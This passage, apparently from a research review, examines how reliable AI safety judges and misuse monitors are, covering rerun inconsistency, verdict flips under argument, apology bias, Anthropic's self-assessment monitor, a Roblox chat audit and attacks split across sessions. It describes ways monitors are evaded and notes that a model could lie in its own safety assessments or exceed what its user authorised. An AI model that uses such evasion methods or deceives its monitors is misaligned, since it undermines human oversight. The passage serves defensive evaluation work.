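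HarmBench's classifier correctly judged about 83% of the original replies in this study, and Llama Guard 3 about 92%. Both were among the judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the test set, and a developer who quotes the figure without naming the test set gives an incomplete result.

### What carries over to requests in dialogue

Both audits had judges assess single replies to single prompts. In the larger one, every request was harmful by design, and the annotators read it in its original form. Nobody had to work out what the user wanted, which is the main task for a judge of harmful requests. The percentages therefore can't tell us how well such a judge would perform.

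The sensitivity to a change of test material probably does carry over. Real users' conversations differ from the judges' training and test data in at least as many ways as attacked replies do, and earlier turns can change verdicts by themselves. A developer needs human labels for conversations from the service where the judge will run, including enough of the suspicious ones that an earlier check would send to the judge.

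The effect of style is harder to test in requests than in replies. A reply that gives instructions still contains them when it is rewritten as a story, so its label should stay the same. When a request for instructions is rewritten as a request for a story, the user may appear to want something else, so the old label may no longer be right. People would have to relabel the new requests, as Eiras and colleagues did with their replies, and some changes in the judge's verdict would be correct.

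### Running the same judge again

The broadest test of consistency is *Jagged Judges*, which researchers at Meta released in August 2026. They tested nine general-purpose models: GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, two versions of Grok 4.1, and Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The models judged material from six datasets, three on safety and one each on toxic language, the detection of AI-written text, and political answers. They judged the political answers once for hedging and once for refusal, which made seven tasks. The researchers ran each task with two labels and again with a five-point scale, for 14 versions in all.

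Each judge first gave a baseline verdict at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable next token. The team then ran three tests that gave the judge no new information. They repeated the identical prompt ten times, added ten different random strings with an instruction to ignore them, and reversed the order of two opposing arguments.

On average across these tests, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2% of its verdicts and Grok 4.1 Reasoning changed 9%, the lowest and highest rates among the judges. Verdicts were less consistent on some tasks. On AEGIS, one of the safety datasets, judges choosing between two labels changed 9% of their verdicts when the prompt was identical and 15% when it contained a random string.

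Older models had the same problem. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), 11 judges compared 2,303 pairs of replies and chose the safer one. On a rerun at temperature zero, Mixtral 8x7B changed none of its choices and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7%. The researchers attribute this partly to the servers, which process requests in batches and calculate slightly differently depending on the batch. These differences can only change a verdict when the model rates the two replies almost equally.

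Individual choices changed, but the changes largely cancelled out, so each chatbot's overall win rate moved by less than one percentage point. An operator who monitors only the total share of conversations flagged could similarly miss inconsistent judgments, because that share could stay steady while some users got a block or an answer more or less at random.

### Arguing with the judge

*Jagged Judges* also tested whether a judge keeps its verdict when someone disputes it. The first scripted challenge was only the question "Are you sure about that assessment?" and an instruction to reconsider. The second gave an argument for the opposite verdict, and the third attributed such an argument to an expert with 15 years of experience. In the fourth, three invented reviewers disagreed with the judge and gave their reasons. The team repeated each challenge for ten turns and also tried a mixture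 of all four.

The last test used an adaptive persuader, a second language model that read each of the judge's answers and wrote a new argument in reply, for up to ten turns. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Reasoning each served as the persuader.

The paper's summary reports flip rates of 25–71% under scripted pushback and 62–91% with a persuader. The first range matches the results for the strongest script, the three reviewers, on the tasks with two labels, averaged over the nine judges for each task. On the three safety tasks, this script flipped 29% to 44% of verdicts, and the simple request to reconsider flipped 19% to 33%. The second range counts an item as flipped if at least one of the three persuaders succeeded. A single persuader flipped about half of the verdicts by the tenth turn.

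A judge's consistency on reruns did not predict how well it kept its verdicts when challenged with arguments. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when nothing of substance changed, but it kept only 51% of its verdicts on average across the six kinds of challenge. Grok 4.1 Reasoning was the least consistent on reruns but kept 81%, more than any other judge.

The team chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, which inflates the rates. To measure the effect, they drew a random sample from WildGuard without this filter and repeated the test with two labels. The scripted challenges flipped 12% to 20% of verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the harder items. The result for persuaders was about 70% in both samples. This check covered only one dataset, so the effect of the filter on the other tasks is unknown.

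Most judges in use today return one verdict and never receive a reply, so the relevant result for them is the 2–9% figure for trivial changes. The results on pushback would matter if blocked users could appeal by arguing with the judge, or if several AI agents discussed a decision.

A user can also put persuasive text in the conversation before the judge reads it. *Jagged Judges* didn't test whether this has the same effect as pushback, but *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) provides indirect evidence. Kim and Khashabi had models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model a different answer and the reasoning behind it. Models accepted the opposing answer more often when it came as a follow-up message from a user than when they had to choose between the two answers side by side.

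A judge reading a transcript is closer to the second situation, because the user's argument is addressed to the chatbot and the judge has not yet given a verdict. This is some reason to expect a smaller effect, but the study used questions with one correct answer, which are quite unlike decisions about a user's intent. The study also found that users' rebuttals were more persuasive when they included detailed reasoning, even if the reasoning led to a wrong answer, and users can give a lot of detailed reasoning in a long conversation.

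### Whether a flip corrects the verdict

A flip could be an improvement if the first verdict was wrong. *Jagged Judges* tests this on the five of its six datasets that have reference labels. Under the scripted challenges, 56% to 63% of flips moved away from the label, compared with 70% under adaptive persuaders. Only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge showed a statistically significant tendency towards the label.

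Arguing with these judges therefore made them less accurate, but they may still have responded to the quality of the arguments. Suppose a judge is right about 75 of 100 items and a challenge flips one verdict in five at random. The challenge will turn 15 right verdicts into wrong ones and five wrong ones into right ones, so 75% of the flips will be harmful simply because 75% of the verdicts were right to begin with. If only 60% of the flips were harmful, the judge would have changed its wrong verdicts at a higher rate than its right ones, but it would still have become less accurate.

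The experiment challenged every verdict, right or wrong. In a real appeal system, users with a good case might be more likely to appeal, so a judge that reversed its verdicts fairly often could be useful. The system would have to record how often appeals succeed and have people review a sample of the appeals.

### Two labels or a graded scale

The choice of scale affected how often judges changed their verdicts and in which direction. The following table gives the percentage of verdicts that differed from the baseline after one challenge and after ten, averaged over the datasets and judges.

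| Challenge | Two labels, after 1 | Two labels, after 10 | Five points, after 1 | Five points, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to reconsider | 14.0 | 26.7 | 0.5 | 12.3 |
| Counterargument | 19.4 | 24.0 | 5.8 | 10.0 |
| Expert's opinion | 21.5 | 26.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Three reviewers | 32.3 | 43.5 | 22.0 | 39.6 |
| Mixture of scripts | 21.7 | 37.1 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5 | 54.5 | 10.2 | 44.5 |

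When judges chose between two labels, a large share of the flips came at the first challenge. On the five-point scale, judges tended to drift over several turns, and under the two strongest kinds of pressure they eventually flipped almost as often as with two labels.

The five-point scale looks more stable partly because the researchers counted a change on it as a flip only if the verdict moved at least two points. A change from 2 to 3 did not count, but it would turn an answer into a block for an operator that blocks everything rated 3 or higher. The fairest comparison for such an operator would convert the scores to actions and then count how many actions changed.

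With two labels, flips more often went towards the restrictive verdict, such as "unsafe", while on the five-point scale they more often went towards the permissive end. The researchers suggest that a judge can become more lenient gradually through intermediate scores, whereas with two labels it has to reverse its verdict.

The restrictive tendency with two labels is weak in the safety tasks. In the three safety tasks, 49% to 61% of flips were restrictive, compared with 86% to 88% in the political tasks. The permissive tendency of the five-point scale is clearer, since only 22% to 37% of flips in the safety tasks were restrictive. These shares also depend on how the baseline verdicts were split, because a judge that starts by calling most items safe can flip those items only towards "unsafe".

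The experiment didn't measure the main advantage of a graded scale, which is that an operator can choose the threshold for each action. The number of points on the scale also seems to matter. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Agreement between people and models was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on the 0–10 scale. Only 25 of the items came from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic statements, and the rest covered other things, such as summary quality. The study didn't include a two-label scale, so it doesn't show whether a safety judge should give a score at all.

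### Wording that should make no difference

Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so a judge may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested this by adding one sentence of apology and refusal to the start of a reply and leaving the rest unchanged, including any harmful material. They then asked judges which version was safer, and the right answer was always a tie.

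GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, with a net preference of up to 98%. Most of the other judges also favoured it, but Command R preferred the version without the apology, and Command R Plus nearly always correctly rated the two versions as tied. The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test that compared replies from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's replies changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points, while swapping the order of the replies changed it by up to 29.

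Most safety judges don't compare replies, so these numbers don't apply to them directly. An apology could still mislead a judge that reads the last exchange to decide whether an attack worked, much as replies that refuse first and then comply misled classifiers in the HarmBench tests. A developer can test for this weakness by adding an apology to replies with known labels and counting how many of the judge's verdicts change.

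A judge's prompt can also contain irrelevant information. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the chatbot whose replies they were rating. Depending on the version of the prompt, low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would reach millions of users. Three open models judged 1,520 replies with each version and with a neutral prompt.

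The largest effect was on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model judging borderline replies to HarmBench requests. It labeled 33.1% of them unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with the prompt stating that high scores would lead to wider release. The researchers had expected the second prompt to make judges stricter.

The effect is less general than the paper suggests. Its full tables contain 72 comparisons with the neutral prompt on the two safety datasets. The share of replies called unsafe fell in 46 of them, stayed the same in ten and rose in 16. It fell in 30 of the 36 comparisons on HarmBench requests, but in only 16 of the 36 on WildGuard. The paper groups the unchanged results with the falls when it calculates statistical significance. Some of the falls were improvements. Qwen2.5 wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless HarmBench replies with the neutral prompt and 7.3% with each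 of the other prompts.

Each judge rated each reply only once per prompt, and the DeepSeek-R1 model ran at a temperature that allows random variation. Some of its verdicts would have changed on a second neutral run, and the experiment can't distinguish this random variation from the effect of the prompt.

Gupta and colleagues also searched the DeepSeek-R1 model's written reasoning for words related to the stated consequences and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that monitoring the reasoning would not reveal the influence. But the search may have failed, because the terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which would probably appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of dangerous replies.

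There is no good reason to tell a judge what will happen to the chatbot, so the easy remedy is to leave that out of the prompt. The study didn't test whether a judge becomes more lenient when its prompt mentions that a flag may close the user's account, which would be more useful to know.

### What agreement between judges can reveal

*Jagged Judges* compared three predictors of which verdicts would flip under pressure. The best was the size of the majority among the nine judges' baseline verdicts. Judges changed their verdicts more often on items with smaller majorities. This correlation averaged 0.59 in magnitude, compared with 0.42 for the share of identical verdicts on reruns and 0.37 for stability when the order of arguments changed. The relationship with majority size held in all 84 combinations of task and challenge.

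When judges split, the item is probably ambiguous. In WildGuard, the three-reviewer challenge flipped 37% of two-label verdicts on items where human annotators disagreed and 27% on items where they all agreed. An operator could run several judges on doubtful cases and send the splits to a person. Nine judges per case would be expensive, and the study did not establish how well two or three would work. Rerunning one judge costs less but is a weaker check.

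Unanimous verdicts can still be wrong, even when the judges share a detailed constitution. Schwinn and colleagues measured agreement with a score based on entropy. If *p* is the share of judges that call a reply harmful, the score is

*S* = 1 − *H*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

With four judges, the agreement score is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges' verdicts mostly disagreed with the human labels.

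These findings are compatible because disagreement shows that at least one judge is wrong, but judges can also agree by making the same mistake. Choosing judges with different weaknesses helps somewhat. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took the majority vote of three judges, two of which had opposite preferences about the order of replies. This panel was less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, but apologies and the order of replies still affected its decisions.

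*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small study of multi-turn attacks, used an attacking model to pursue five harmful objectives against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, for up to ten rounds each. The same three models then served as a panel of judges, scoring every reply from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the median score decided the result. Each judge received the objective and the current round's reply, but no earlier rounds.

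All three judges scored each of the four successful attacks 4 or 5. Most of their disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2, over whether a refusal was hard or soft. This distinction does not matter to an operator who only needs to know whether the chatbot complied, so the rate of identical scores understates how often the judges' scores would have led such an operator to the same action.

Owiredu-Ashley writes that the median prevented errors by individual judges, but without human labels this shows only that the majority outvoted those judges. The study had 15 conversations, one for each pairing of objective and chatbot. Three of the four successful attacks worked in the first round and the other in the second, so the panel never had to recognise full compliance late in a conversation.

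## Evidence from judges in use

Most of the evidence so far comes from conversations that people had already labelled. A judge in use reads real traffic, which nobody has labelled. The operator knows which conversations the judge flagged and, if people review the flags, how many were correct, but not how many harmful conversations the judge missed.

### A chatbot that assesses its own conversations

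Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a judge that Anthropic has run since June 2026. The judge is the chatbot itself. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude's assessment covers

- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request,
- what kind of harm it involves,
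- how urgently a person should review it,
- whether Claude refused,
- what led to the assessment, in one sentence.

The first item is a verdict on the request, and the fourth records how Claude responded, so a reviewer can tell a refused attempt from one that may have succeeded.

The method adds little computation because it reuses work Claude has already done. To produce a reply, Claude processes the whole conversation and keeps the intermediate results for each token in a store called the KV cache. Claude can continue from these results to make the assessment, so the only extra work is reading a short instruction and writing a few tokens. A separate judge has no such store and must process the transcript from the beginning, usually with a long policy as well. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that the added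 computation is under 2% on real traffic, that users never see the assessment, and that Claude doesn't see it in later turns.

A short instruction has no room for a detailed policy, so Claude has to learn the policy in training. According to 凤凰网, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full rules and wrote example assessments, and Anthropic fine-tuned Claude to reproduce them. The training counted errors only in the assessment, not in the conversation before it, so that Claude would learn to assess harmful requests without learning to write or answer them. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewarded Claude for a valid format, for the right verdict, category, subcategory and refusal status, and for a priority score close to the stronger model's.

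This makes self-assessment more like a trained classifier than a judge that reads its policy, but the instruction can still include exceptions. For example, an administrator can add a note that a customer has permission to look for weaknesses in a particular open-source system. Claude then passes work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else.

### What it caught

At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

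More capable models did better. Across four model sizes, again with 1% false positives, 凤凰网 reports recall of about 16% for the smallest and 96% for the largest. It doesn't explain how the 96% relates to Fable 5's 78%, and the two tests may have used different conversations. The trend supports Anthropic's claim that the judge will improve as the chatbot does. But if a large Claude model also supplied the labels in this test, part of the trend may only show that larger models are better at reproducing that model's labels.

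Anthropic also tested types of harm that were missing from the training data. When the team removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud, recall on the missing type hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% or more. Claude evidently already had enough information about fraud to apply what it had learned from other categories.

The earlier base-rate example used a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 1%, and only about 7% of its flags were right. Anthropic reduces this problem by looking for repeated flags. Each day, the system groups flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags go to the safety team.

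An example with invented numbers shows why grouping flags by organisation helps. Suppose one organisation has 200 conversations a day, all harmless, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them at random. That organisation gets two flags a day on average, and ten or more on about one day in 25,000. A second organisation also has 200 conversations a day, but 20 are harmful. If the judge catches 78% of those and still wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the second organisation averages about 17 flags a day. A threshold of ten flags a day would separate the two organisations almost perfectly.

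Real errors are less random than this. For example, a company that tests its clients' security could get dozens of flags every day, and the permission notes help in such cases. Grouping also does little to catch an account that makes one serious request a month.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, and that it helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 gives several examples. One customer using Claude's API accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, flags led to a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to automate romance scams. The system also recorded attempts to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models, and cases in which Claude, working as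 an agent, did things its user had not authorised.

These discoveries are better evidence than the 78%, because they concern real misuse that existing safeguards had missed. But the child-abuse and scam cases both involved large-scale misuse. An account with 100,000 violations would stand out even if the judge missed most of them, so finding it is weak evidence of how well the judge detects a single harmful conversation.

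### A yardstick made of another model's flags

The 78% is the share of conversations flagged by a stronger classifier that Claude's self-assessment also catches, and the stronger classifier can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment catches 78% of the 800, or 624. It might also catch anywhere from none to all of the other 200, so its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%.

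If Claude flagged any of those 200 conversations, they would count as false positives, because the stronger model had labelled them harmless. Claude's self-assessment would then score worse for catching harm that the stronger model missed. If the stronger model also wrongly flagged some harmless conversations, Claude would score better for flagging them too.

A model trained to judge by another model is more likely to share its mistakes. As 凤凰网 points out, Claude learned from a stronger model how to assess conversations, so it probably can't recognise misuse in areas that the stronger model doesn't understand. Testing Claude against labels from that model, or a closely related one, wouldn't reveal the problem. To find such misuse, people would have to label a sample of the conversations, including some that both models had passed.

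### Can a misled model judge the conversation that misled it?

*Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) sets out the main objection. O'Shei, a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, accepts that small moderation models often misunderstand context, but argues that they are separate from whatever prompt persuaded the chatbot to cooperate. If a user has convinced Claude that an attack is authorised research, asking Claude for a safety verdict works only if the question makes it reconsider.

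In a cascade, this would be an extreme case of correlated errors. The judge would be most likely to pass the conversations in which the chatbot had given harmful help, because the same false story would cause both errors.

High overall recall could hide this weakness, because the conversations that Claude refused are presumably easy for it to flag afterwards. Suppose Claude refused 60% of the conversations on the stronger classifier's list and later flagged 95% of those. It could then reach 78% overall recall by flagging only about half of the conversations in which it complied. Since each assessment records whether Claude refused, Anthropic could calculate recall separately for the two groups.

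There is some reason to expect a model to do better as a judge than as an assistant. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes frontier models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may answer a question it would classify as harmful. A basic judging prompt did relatively well in that project's tests. A model that complies with a harmful request can therefore sometimes recognise the harm when asked to judge it. This is less reassuring when the user has spent many turns giving the model reasons to think the request is harmless.

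The closest test is an experiment in which Anthropic used self-assessment to block attacks as they happened. According to 凤凰网, the attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. The article attributes the small drop to feedback, since an attacker who gets blocked knows which message caused it and can try another version. This is a good reason to run the judge in the background, where attackers can't see its verdicts. But the result also fits O'Shei's objection, because an attacker who keeps trying may eventually find a story that misleads both the chatbot and the judge.

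A direct test would take conversations in which a jailbreak had worked and have the same model judge each one twice, first as the next turn of the conversation and then as a transcript in a fresh prompt. A different model of similar ability would also judge the transcript. If the first model missed more cases within the conversation than in the transcript, the conversation itself would be affecting its verdict. If it missed cases both ways that the other model caught, the problem would be its own inability to recognize some harmful requests. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Kim and Khashabi found that models yield more readily to a rebuttal in conversation, which suggests that the model would do worse when judging within the conversation.

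Anthropic responds that self-assessment supplements the other classifiers rather than replacing them. O'Shei recommends a similar arrangement, with self-assessment for subtle cases and fixed controls that a model's own reasoning can't override. This is reasonable as long as another layer catches the conversations that mislead Claude. A judge that took no part in the conversation is the obvious candidate, although it costs more to run.

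凤凰网 adds that a future model that deceives people in its replies could also lie in its assessments. Anthropic uses the system to detect both harmful users and misbehaviour by the model, and this problem matters more for the second use.

### An outside audit of chat on Roblox

Anthropic built the judge that its figures describe, but outsiders can sometimes check a system in use by observing what gets through. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) does this for a gaming platform popular with children. The conversations are between people rather than with an AI assistant, but the filter can likewise check one message or many.

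Roblox checks messages before they appear and replaces the parts it rejects with hash signs. The researchers recorded 336 hours of public chat in four popular games in 2024 and 2025, then used text-recognition software to turn the video into about two million messages from 105,214 users. In a check against two hours of manual transcripts, the software recovered 92% of the messages. Roblox had masked some of the text in about 4% of the lines.

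The team divided the messages into 38,856 conversations of 50 lines each, because the same message can be harmless or part of an attempt to groom a child, depending on what surrounds it. A block of 50 lines kept replies together and showed how an exchange developed, but was short enough for a person to review. It also reduced the risk that a language model would overlook something in the middle of a long text. However, a fixed boundary can split an exchange, and a block of public chat mixes several conversations.

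To choose a model for labelling the blocks, the researchers labelled 2,000 of them by hand and tested four models on these. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a few labelled examples in its prompt, found 71% of the unsafe conversations, but only 31% of the conversations it flagged were unsafe by the researchers' labels. Few studies have measured a large prompted judge against human labels on ordinary conversations, and this result is much worse than most benchmark results. Children's slang, missing messages and overlapping conversations probably made the task harder than judging a chat with an assistant.

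In the full collection, the model labelled 5,208 conversations as definitely unsafe. The team then reviewed flagged conversations in each category until they found no new patterns. They upheld 322 of the 440 flags they reviewed, or 73%. The proportion was highest for attempts to move a conversation to another platform (37 of 40) and lowest for sexual content (39 of 80). The 73% doesn't estimate precision for all the model's flags, because the team reviewed only high-confidence flags and sampled each category separately.

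Kaushik and colleagues' 322 confirmed cases are a safer minimum for the amount of unsafe chat than their raw count of flags. They treat their results as a lower bound because the model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in the hand-labelled set, but that follows only if its flags are nearly always right. With 31% precision and 71% recall, if a model flags 1,000 conversations, 314 of them are actually unsafe and the true number of unsafe conversations is about 440, less than half the number flagged.

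Those cases show what the filter missed. In one conversation, two players talked about wanting to see each other, described the cars outside a house, then asked for an address and proposed to meet that day. Roblox masked one message, but the rest of the exchange still made it clear that the conversation was moving toward a meeting. Requests for a username on another app also look ordinary one at a time. The filter did reject whole phrases as well as single words, so it probably did more than match a list of banned terms.

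Masking also showed users what the filter would reject. The team read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages Roblox had masked before. Many of these users changed spellings, used code words, split a phrase across several messages or tried variations until one got through. Anthropic's blocking experiment had the same problem, since seeing a verdict helps people find a way around it.

The audit can't give a miss rate for Roblox's filter because the researchers saw messages only after masking and couldn't check how many of the masked ones were harmful. Some of the lessons also don't apply to chatbots. On Roblox, the judge has to work out which of several speakers is dangerous and which may be a victim, while a chat with an assistant usually has only one person whose intent matters. A judge of chatbot conversations can also use the assistant's replies as evidence, which has no equivalent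 in chats between players.

### Harm spread over several conversations

Showing a judge the full transcript doesn't help if the user has divided the work between several transcripts. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that criminals using AI coding tools broke projects into pieces across sessions and files, so that no single request looked harmful. Researchers at Cisco Talos, a security research group, found this in prompt logs recovered from the criminals' computers.

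A judge that reads one conversation at a time can't detect a harmful request split across sessions, for the same reason that a judge shown only the last message can't tell an executor from an angry former partner. Counting the flags on an account doesn't help much either, because if every piece looks ordinary, an attacker with 50 sessions gets about as many flags as any other user with 50 sessions. Detecting the attack requires comparing the contents of the sessions.

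That requires keeping them, which conflicts with promises that some companies make to their customers. Under zero data retention, the AI company doesn't keep a customer's prompts and replies. Anthropic's older safeguards for these customers screened each request separately. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that this is no longer enough. Some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and such misuse is hard to detect without watching traffic for unusual behaviour.

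The proposed solution, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, stores the conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls and encrypts with its own keys. An automated system reads them there and looks for patterns across requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations as an example of what the system needs to catch. In that operation, an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

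When the system detects a possible threat, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or replies. Staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider can't read the conversations, and Anthropic can't use them to train models or classifiers. The customer's own security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). Eligible customers have been able to use a public test version since November 23, 2026.

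These privacy limits also restrict what Anthropic can learn about the judge's accuracy. Anthropic depends on customers to report which flags were right, and a busy security team may not investigate them all. The arrangement suits cases where a customer's employee or stolen account is causing the trouble, but it is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the reviewers would then be reporting on their own organisation. Anthropic also cannot learn from conversations the judge wrongly passed unless someone discovers the harm by other means.

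Anthropic does not appear to have published a recall or false-positive rate for judging across conversations. OpenAI's safety context addresses the same problem by combining warning signs from separate chats, but there is no public figure for how often it misses an attack split across them. Such rates would be difficult to measure because a tester would need realistic sets of sessions that look harmless individually and are harmful only in combination, along with the ordinary histories of many honest users.

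### What operational records leave out

Companies' case reports are the most vivid records of misuse, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common it is. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. The report also necessarily omits any misuse that went undetected.

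Only one of the misuse cases involved Anthropic's most capable classes of model, Fable and Mythos. Better safeguards could explain that, but so could fewer users, a shorter time in service or attackers who were harder to detect. A rise in reported cases may not mean that misuse increased, either. When Anthropic introduced self-assessment in June, it began to find misuse that it had previously missed, so its count could have risen even if misuse had stayed the same.

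Records also exclude traffic that the judge never processed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such gap, a large one. A low refusal rate, such as that of Constitutional Classifiers++, does not measure how many harmful requests got through.

An operator sometimes finds a missed case by searching again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example, though it concerns models that broke into real systems during tests rather than harmful requests from users. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, which the scan had missed because no judge had received the transcript.

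Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%) to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding all four is encouraging but doesn't establish that recall is high, because a search with only a 50% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four about one time in 16.

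Comparing the results of two detectors can give a rough estimate of how many harmful accounts both have missed. Suppose one finds 80 harmful accounts, the other finds 60, and 40 appear on both lists. The second detector has found half of the first one's accounts. If its chance of finding an account doesn't depend on whether the first detector found that account, the second detector has probably found half of all the harmful accounts, so the total is about 120. The two lists together contain 100, which leaves about 20 undetected.

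Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations, but its independence assumption is doubtful for safety judges. If both detectors find the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, their lists overlap more and the estimate is too low. If both read one conversation at a time, an attack divided between sessions might have almost no chance of appearing on either list. Outsiders can't easily make even this rough estimate because, as *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* points out, they have no access to the leading AI companies' monitoring systems.
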